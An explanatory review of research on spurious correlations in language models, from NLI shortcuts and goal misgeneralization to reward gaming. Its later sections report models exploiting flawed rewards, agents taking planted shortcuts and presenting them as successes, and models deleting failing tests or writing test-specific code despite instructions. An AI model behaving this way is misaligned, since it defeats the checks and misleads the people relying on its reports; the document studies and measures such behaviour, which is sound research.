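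A later experiment gives mixed support. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) used a different projection method to erase several overlap and negation features at once. BERT's accuracy on SNLI fell from 80.1% to 62.6%, but RoBERTa's fell only from 84.3% to 82.3%. They erased fewer features from RoBERTa, which may account for part of the difference.

In 2021, Michael Mendelson and Yonatan Belinkov reported the puzzling result that debiasing can make a spurious feature easier to detect in a model's representation. Joshi and colleagues expected this for necessary features, because a model that has learned what "not good" means must still represent the "not". In their last test, they measured how much the representation helps to compress a list of which examples have the feature. A higher number means the feature is easier to extract.

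| Training method | Word overlap | Negation | Punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.5 | 2.6 | 47.6 |
| Subsampling (balanced data) | 3.6 | 2.6 | 10.2 |
| Group DRO (minimises the loss on the worst group) | 4.7 | 2.8 | 14.7 |
| Product of experts | 4.2 | 2.8 | 42.9 |
| Debiased focal loss | 3.9 | 2.9 | 48.5 |

No method made overlap or negation harder to extract. As expected, punctuation became harder to extract with the other methods, much harder with subsampling and group DRO but only slightly harder with the product of experts, the approach behind DRiFt. Debiased focal loss, which gives more weight to examples where the spurious feature does not predict the label, did not make punctuation harder to extract. Even after subsampling, a simple classifier could detect the "!!" with 97.7% accuracy. So finding a feature inside a model is weak evidence that the model relies on it as a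 shortcut.

### Why challenge sets disagree

Researchers can test whether a model relies on an irrelevant feature, such as a film title, by changing it and checking that the prediction stays the same. This test does not work for a necessary feature such as "not", because changing it should change the prediction. Researchers instead need examples that share the feature but have different labels, which requires changing something else in the sentence. A model may then fail because of that other change.

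Joshi and colleagues demonstrated the problem with word overlap by comparing accuracy on two sets of non-entailment pairs. RoBERTa-large correctly classified 56.2% of those in HANS and 93.6% of those in MNLI's development set in which over 80% of the hypothesis words occur in the premise. BERT-base scored 12.9% and 82.5%. Many HANS pairs depend on constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as the passive voice or the adverb in "Probably the artists saw the authors", which does not entail that the artists saw them. A model that has not learned how "probably" affects entailment can get this pair wrong even if it does not simply equate overlap with entailment.

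A low HANS score therefore shows that a model fails on these sentences, but not how much of the failure comes from the overlap shortcut. Likewise, improvements on HANS, including those from DRiFt and from larger models, don't show how much less a model relies on the shortcut. But unfamiliar grammar cannot be the whole explanation. RoBERTa-large got 99.9% of the entailment pairs in HANS right, so nearly all its errors were in the direction that the shortcut predicts. The MNLI score may also overstate the model's ability, because a model could solve some of the MNLI pairs with a second shortcut based on negation, as it could in the MNLI training data.

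Models still make one-sided errors on HANS. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), fine-tuned models predicted entailment for 94.7% of HANS examples. Adding a graph of each sentence's meaning to the text pushed the models towards non-entailment, even for pairs with high overlap. The change would not show up in overall accuracy, because half of the examples are labeled entailment.

### Other definitions of a spurious correlation

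Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, took the strict view that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious in a language-understanding task. With two labels, each label should have a probability of 0.5 given any single word. To show how human habits create an imbalance, they imagined a writer who discards a fraction r of the negative examples containing a word such as "amazing". The share of positive labels among the remaining examples with that word is 1/(2 − r), or two-thirds if r is one half. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't remove the imbalance, and it makes smaller imbalances statistically detectable. In SNLI, their statistical test found that even "for" and "to" were associated with the neutral label.

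Gardner and colleagues accepted that "amazing" is useful for classifying real reviews, but objected to it as evidence that a machine understands language. Joshi and colleagues replied that predictions should depend on a necessary word, and that this dependence is a fault only when the model ignores the other words it needs. Both groups want a model to interpret words in combination, so their positions are closer than they look.

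Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, started from the requirement that changing irrelevant information Z in an input, such as the cuisine in "tasty Mexican food", should not change the prediction. The right way to train for this depends on the causal structure of the data. When a reviewer's rating shapes the text, predictions should be independent of Z among reviews with the same rating. When readers' votes on a review depend on its text, and a common cause links Z to the votes, predictions should be independent of Z overall. Using the wrong condition can throw away useful information.

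Joshi and colleagues objected that this requirement fails for necessary features and that the main results assume a purely spurious correlation. The second objection is only partly right, because the results for text shaped by the label do not need that assumption. Veitch and colleagues also let the analyst choose Z, so the analyst can leave the word "not" out of it.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, showed that neither of these criteria implies the other. If reviewers happen to like pizza, the word "pizza" predicts a positive review, although changing it to "sushi" would not alter the sentiment. The opposite happens if four reviews are equally common: "was great" and "wasn't disappointing", which are positive, and "was disappointing" and "wasn't great", which are negative. Each word appears equally often with both labels, so no word predicts the sentiment on its own,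 but changing any one of them reverses it. Eisenstein concluded that a useful definition of spuriousness requires knowledge of the task.

### Problems with PN and PS

The definition by Joshi and colleagues also requires such knowledge. Read strictly, it makes nearly every feature spurious, because some context can almost always cancel its effect. They admitted that this may be too strict and suggested treating a feature as non-spurious if its PS is high, but they set no threshold.

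The formula for PS also fits poorly with the ordinary meaning of "sufficient". In one of Joshi and colleagues' synthetic tasks, the label of a list of numbers is 1 if the first two numbers match, and a 2 anywhere in the list reverses the label. They treat the 2 as a necessary spurious feature. But adding a 2 to a list that has no 2 and the label 0 always changes the label to 1, so PS is 1 and spuriousness is 0. The formula leaves out the lists that already have the label 1, where adding a 2 would change it to 0.

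PN depends on how researchers change the feature. Ravuru and Srivastava describe overlap and negation as logically independent of whether one sentence follows from another. They had GPT-4o rewrite examples to remove these features without changing the label, and 94 of 100 audited rewrites kept the correct label. With such rewrites, PN would be close to zero instead of 0.7 or 0.8. Both descriptions are reasonable because a model has to read "not" where it occurs, but a writer can contradict "The shop is open" without it, by writing "The shop is closed". Removing the overlap features also lowered the predicted probability of entailment by 11 to 15 points, so the models were using overlap beyond what the meaning required.

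Estimating PN and PS requires someone to check the label of each altered example, and the definitions do not provide a way to train a model on necessary features. Joshi and colleagues suggested collecting counterfactual examples that change one chosen feature at a time, but left the method to future work.

Few researchers have adopted the distinction. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* surveyed 287 papers and found that only 12 defined spuriousness causally, while 126 defined it by whether a correlation generalises and 104 by whether it is relevant to the task. The survey cites Joshi and colleagues as an example of the relevance view, but quotes only their description of irrelevant features. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) divides features into relevant and spurious. *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented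 Language Models Against Spurious Features* (2025) uses "spurious" only for features unrelated to meaning. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), a language model makes the final decision about whether a feature is spurious for a given task, a judgement that Eisenstein thought unavoidable.

*Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) uses the probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) to check models' explanations. It asked models to rank three features behind each answer, then measured each feature's necessity and sufficiency by changing the input. For Anthropic's Sonnet 5, the correlation between the stated ranking and measured necessity was about 0.57 in both tasks. For sufficiency, it was 0.27 in one task and 0.70 in the other, a difference that a single measure of importance would have hidden.

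Joshi and colleagues hoped that large language models would handle necessary features better because their training data contains many more constructions. Some of these models still handle negation poorly. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) describes an audit by Elkins and Chun (2026) in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time when the prompt contained a simple negation and 100% of the time when it contained a compound one.

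## What the work shows about misgeneralization in prompted and reward-trained models

A system that acts can follow a wrong rule through a long series of steps, whereas a classifier that follows a shortcut gives wrong labels. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) is about agents trained by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system tries out actions and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. In one example, an agent learned to play a video game in which a coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still got past the obstacles but ran to the end of the level instead of collecting the coin.

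*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the definition to any kind of machine learning. A model meets the definition if, in the new setting, it can do what the designers intended but its behaviour fits some other goal. The model does not have to represent a goal internally or want anything.

He's film-review classifier and the coin agent have the same basic problem. Two rules fit the training data (recommendation or punctuation for the classifier, coin or end of the level for the agent), and only new cases in which the rules give different results show which one the model learned. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* also compares the problem to that of classifiers that use unreliable features. According to *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), the problem requires either training environments with too little variety or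 a proxy that matches the intended goal in training but diverges from it later. Both conditions also apply to MNLI, where few examples contradict the overlap rule.

BERT's wrong labels on HANS are not evidence that BERT pursues a goal. Joshi and colleagues argued that some of the errors may come from grammar the model never learned, so it isn't clear that they meet even the broader 2022 definition. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses the term "capability misgeneralization" for failures of ability. A better model of the world would help an agent with this problem, but it would make an agent with the wrong goal more effective at pursuing that goal. Even for agents, the two failures are often hard to tell apart, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) concludes that researchers could not yet prove that any example involved a learned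 goal.

### Prompts that fit two rules

With in-context learning, a model infers a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023), Si, Friedman, He He and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-3 on prompts whose 16 examples fitted two rules equally well. In one prompt, every example labelled 1 was a favourable film review and every example labelled 0 was an unfavourable restaurant review, so the label could stand for sentiment or topic.

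The researchers tested the models on 1,200 examples for which the two rules gave opposite answers, such as favourable restaurant reviews. They measured a model's preference for a rule h as

accuracy on h = (number of test examples where f(x) = h(x)) / 1,200,

where f(x) is the model's answer. The accuracies on the two rules add up to 100%, and 50% on each means that the model has no overall preference.

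The original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002 both generally preferred sentiment to features such as length or the presence of the word "food". Neither had a clear preference between the toxicity of a comment and features such as the religion it mentioned. On NLI and on yes/no questions about a passage, the original GPT-3 tended to follow the alternative feature, while text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions, preferred the standard task. Si and colleagues noted that this training may have included similar tasks, so text-davinci-002 was not necessarily better at working out what a user wants. On MNLI, the original GPT-3 followed the genre of the text in 88–89% of cases and word overlap in 69.5%, but negation words in only 41.9%.

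The researchers then tried to steer the models towards one rule. They used meaningful label words ("positive" instead of 1), an instruction, a short explanation after each example, or unambiguous examples in place of half the original ones. The table shows the average accuracy on the target rule. The columns for the standard task leave out sentiment, which the models already preferred.

| Change to the prompt | Original GPT-3, standard task | Instruction-trained, standard task | Original GPT-3, alternative feature | Instruction-trained, alternative feature |
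|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5 | 59.1 | 46.9 | 30.5 |
| Label words | 51.4 | 66.2 | 62.5 | 54.9 |
| Instruction | 41.1 | 71.3 | 44.5 | 54.7 |
| Explanations | 53.9 | 66.0 | 61.2 | 64.3 |
| Unambiguous examples | 52.4 | 68.5 | 65.5 | 51.6 |

Instructions hardly affected the original GPT-3. They had more effect on the instruction-trained model, but when told to use an alternative feature, that model followed it only about 55% of the time. Results varied widely around these averages. On MNLI, using genre names as labels raised the instruction-trained model's accuracy on one pair of genres from 28.7% to 95.5%, while telling the same model to use word overlap lowered its accuracy on overlap from 39.2% to 35.4%.

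Label words and explanations sometimes worked better than unambiguous examples. Si and colleagues thought that in-context learning might partly consist of recognising a familiar task rather than learning the rule from the examples. They concluded that simple prompting cannot systematically align a model with what the user intends. The paper itself makes this link to alignment, but it concerns classification, and the experiment does not test whether the models' preferences amount to goals. Both models are long out of date, so their individual preferences are mainly of historical interest.

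### How a learned reward goes wrong

In RL, the model being trained generates the texts that the reward function scores. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022), with He He as last author, showed how this can magnify a spurious correlation.

A learned reward takes three steps. Designers collect human ratings of texts, train a reward model to predict the ratings, and then use RL to train a text generator to earn high predicted ratings. In these experiments, the generator learned to maximise the average of

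R(x, y) − β[log π(y | x) − log p_MLE(y | x)].

R is the reward for output y given input x, π gives the generator's probabilities, and p_MLE gives those of an earlier version that only learned to imitate reference texts. The second term penalizes the generator for moving away from the earlier version, and β sets the penalty's strength. Pang and colleagues use "reward gaming" to mean that a generator's reward becomes high while it produces poor outputs with some undesirable pattern.

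The controlled tests used Sudoku because a program can check whether a grid is valid. The generator received the first 36 to 80 cells of a valid grid and had to fill in the rest. Its reward was the reward model's estimate of the probability that the completed grid was valid. In the first test, the reward model was trained on a million grids, half of them labelled valid. Of the grids labelled valid, 500 (0.05% of the total) were invalid, and no other grids ended in 7. The design imitates human raters who make the same mistake on one rare kind of text.

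The reward model classified 99.3% of the test grids correctly, but it accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that the researchers tried. The test score could not reveal this because only about one test grid in 2,000 ended in 7, and those grids had the same wrong label. During RL, the share of outputs ending in 7 rose to about 85%, compared with 0.1% of the correct answers. The average reward rose above 0.8, which should have meant over 80% of the outputs were valid, but fewer than 15% were. A generator that only imitated the grids labelled valid, including the 500 wrong ones, succeeded 74.7% of the time.

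In He's earlier work, a few hundred counterexamples helped BERT overcome a shortcut. This reward model had no counterexamples, since every grid ending in 7 was labelled valid. A classifier with the same flaw would lose almost no accuracy on ordinary data, because that ending is so rare there. In RL, the generator controls how often the ending occurs, and training made it the most common one.

The second test had no labelling errors. The reward model was trained on 200,000 valid grids and 200,000 invalid ones, and 99.9% of the invalid grids repeated a number in the last row. Pang and colleagues call this a naturally occurring spurious correlation, although a valid grid must have no repeats in that row. A grid without one can still break other rules. The reward model was 99.9% accurate on its test data. Early in RL, most outputs had no repeat in the last row, and 92.8% of those outputs were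 invalid. The reward model gave these invalid grids an average reward of 0.983, compared with 0.999 for valid grids, so satisfying the other rules raised the generator's reward very little.

A reward can also be inaccurate on texts that its training data never covered. When every grid in the data ended in 1, the reward model wrongly accepted 1 of 1,000 invalid grids with that ending, but 659 of 1,000 with other endings. Fewer than 10% of the generator's outputs were then valid. The researchers saw the same problem when they rewarded a summariser for being faithful to its source articles. The shortest summary in the rating data had seven tokens (words or pieces of words), but over 90% of the summaries after RL had two or fewer.

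Their translation example used Chinese-to-English translations in which experts had marked the errors. The reward for each word was the predicted chance that it was not part of an error. Experts had left 98.3% of ellipses ("...") unmarked, and during RL the share of translations with an ellipsis rose to more than three quarters. The translations did not improve, and their BLEU score, which measures word overlap with a human translation, fell from 23.1 before RL to at most 21.0 afterwards. In another run, the translator overused "conduct" and wrote that countries had "been able to conduct the evidence". Pang and colleagues suspect that if designers blocked one such word, the model would overuse others that are harder to notice.

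The experiments show that reward gaming can happen, but they don't measure how often it does. The models were small, and in the Sudoku tests Pang and colleagues chose the β that gave the highest reward, which favours gaming. They themselves link the work to safety, presenting it as a text-generation example of a problem already familiar in RL and AI safety.

### Fixes and their limits

One remedy is a larger β, which keeps the generator closer to the imitation model and so to texts that the reward model can judge. But the imitation model may be poor, especially when reference texts are scarce. Designers also need a second measure of quality to choose β. In another translation experiment, long translations became more repetitive even with a large β. Another remedy is to train a discriminator to tell generated texts from reference texts, then penalise outputs it identifies as generated. Pang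 and colleagues expected this to catch only obvious failures.

Repairing the reward addresses the cause more directly. Designers can keep collecting human ratings of the generator's latest outputs. In the Sudoku test, this would quickly supply invalid grids ending in 7 with the correct label. Pang and colleagues called this approach effective but expensive. It also relies on raters to notice bad outputs, and it cannot remove a bias they share. He He later co-wrote *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025, listed on dblp under *He He 0001*), a paper on how training on human feedback can make models more misleading.

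### Reasoning effort as a sign of a shortcut

Many newer language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and designers often reward only the final answer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, points out that a model can then earn the same reward whether it derives the answer or writes text that only looks like a derivation. Wang, Joshi, Barbara Plank, Rico Angell and He (2025) proposed a way to tell the two apart in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, according to ML Anthology's *Joshi, Nitish*. They use the broader term "reward hacking" for any exploitation of flaws in a reward.

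Their method, TRACE, assumes that a model exploits a flaw when this is easier than solving the task. A model that solves a hard problem should need most of its reasoning to answer. If it can earn the reward after a small part of the reasoning, the rest probably did not produce the answer. The researchers cut the reasoning off at several points, make the model answer, and record how often the answer earns the reward. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of this rate plotted against the share of the reasoning used. A response counts as hacking if its score is higher than the model's average before RL.

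Wang and colleagues tested TRACE on maths and coding tasks in which they had planted flaws, such as an answer leaked in the prompt. For one 3-billion-parameter model, TRACE detected hacking with an F1 score of nearly 1.0 in maths and about 0.6 in coding. A larger language model that read the reasoning for signs of cheating scored about 0.7 in maths and less than 0.1 in coding. Sorting responses by TRACE score also let a language model identify one of the planted flaws without being told what to look for.

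TRACE resembles the hypothesis-only test for NLI, in which success with too little information points to a shortcut. But a model may also answer early because the problem is easy or because it can guess from a few options. To label true cases of hacking, Wang and colleagues changed the leaked answer or removed the flaw and checked whether the model still succeeded. Designers can't do this when they don't know the flaw. TRACE is also less sensitive if the model already exploits flaws before RL, and Wang and colleagues expect it to become less reliable if designers train models to lower their TRACE scores.

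Wang and colleagues connect their work to safety, calling reward hacking a significant threat and presenting TRACE as a tool for overseeing AI systems. He He now offers to mentor projects on reward hacking and monitoring through MATS, a research training programme.

### He's 2022 view and the later evidence

In a talk on 4 November 2022, He concluded that dealing with all the spurious features in language tasks is "a hard battle", but that pretraining and scaling had consistently made models more robust "so far". She repeated both conclusions on 2 December. *Hard battles and easy victories in robustifying NLP models* (He, 2022) supported the conclusion about pretraining and scaling with preliminary results from the 13-billion and 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 models. When a spurious feature predicted every label in the prompt, the larger model still seemed to infer the intended task. More examples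 also helped, even though they all contained the same spurious correlation.

Later evidence supports the first conclusion but is mixed on the second. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, by researchers at Scale AI, covers 162 fine-tuned Llama models, one for each combination of three sizes, three training methods, nine spurious patterns and two levels of contamination. More spurious data often lowered accuracy, but accuracy rose slightly in some maths tests. The best training method depended on the task. On questions about a document, with irrelevant words or dates as the spurious cue, models that imitated reference answers scored about 40–48%, while those that learned from better and worse answers scored about 30–34%. The second group did better in maths. The researchers thought that larger models might be more robust overall but called the evidence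 inconclusive. With only one model per combination, small differences may be due to chance.

Current models also take shortcuts when they solve problems. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes cases in which models reach correct answers to frontier science questions by invalid methods. The researchers suspect that rewarding correct final answers encourages this, because guessing and checking always yields at least as much reward as giving up, but they have not tested this. Weaker models took such shortcuts more often, according to a summary of work by Ren and colleagues in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026).

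That result fits He's view of scaling, but Pang and colleagues had already cited a contrary result. In simulated tasks such as traffic control, Pan and colleagues (2022) found that more capable agents were better at exploiting flawed rewards and scored lower on the true reward. Both results can be right, because a stronger model has less need for a shortcut when it can solve the task, but is also more likely to find a shortcut that earns more reward than the real solution.

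Some agents that take shortcuts can describe them. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. GPT-5.4 took them in 51–58% of runs and Sonnet 4.6 in 67–71%, depending on the software that ran the agent. In 42.7% of the 681 runs with reward hacking, the agent identified the shortcut in its text and presented it as a successful strategy. These failures differ from BERT's errors on HANS because the agent's text shows that it had distinguished the shortcut from the rest of the task. They are closer to goal misgeneralization, though they do not prove that the agent had learned a goal.

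According to *Breaking Bad* (2026), models often delete a failing test or write code that only passes that test, even when explicitly told not to. An internal signal that the task was going badly tended to rise before such a hack, which fits Wang and colleagues' assumption that models take shortcuts when the real task is harder. However, one of the experiments included only five runs with hacking.

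The strongest claim about safety comes from outside He's work. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom describe an experiment at Anthropic in which models that learned to hack rewards in coding tasks then behaved badly in unrelated evaluations. He's experiments on shortcuts and rewards measure the effect on the task the model was learning, so they are not direct evidence of this wider misalignment.
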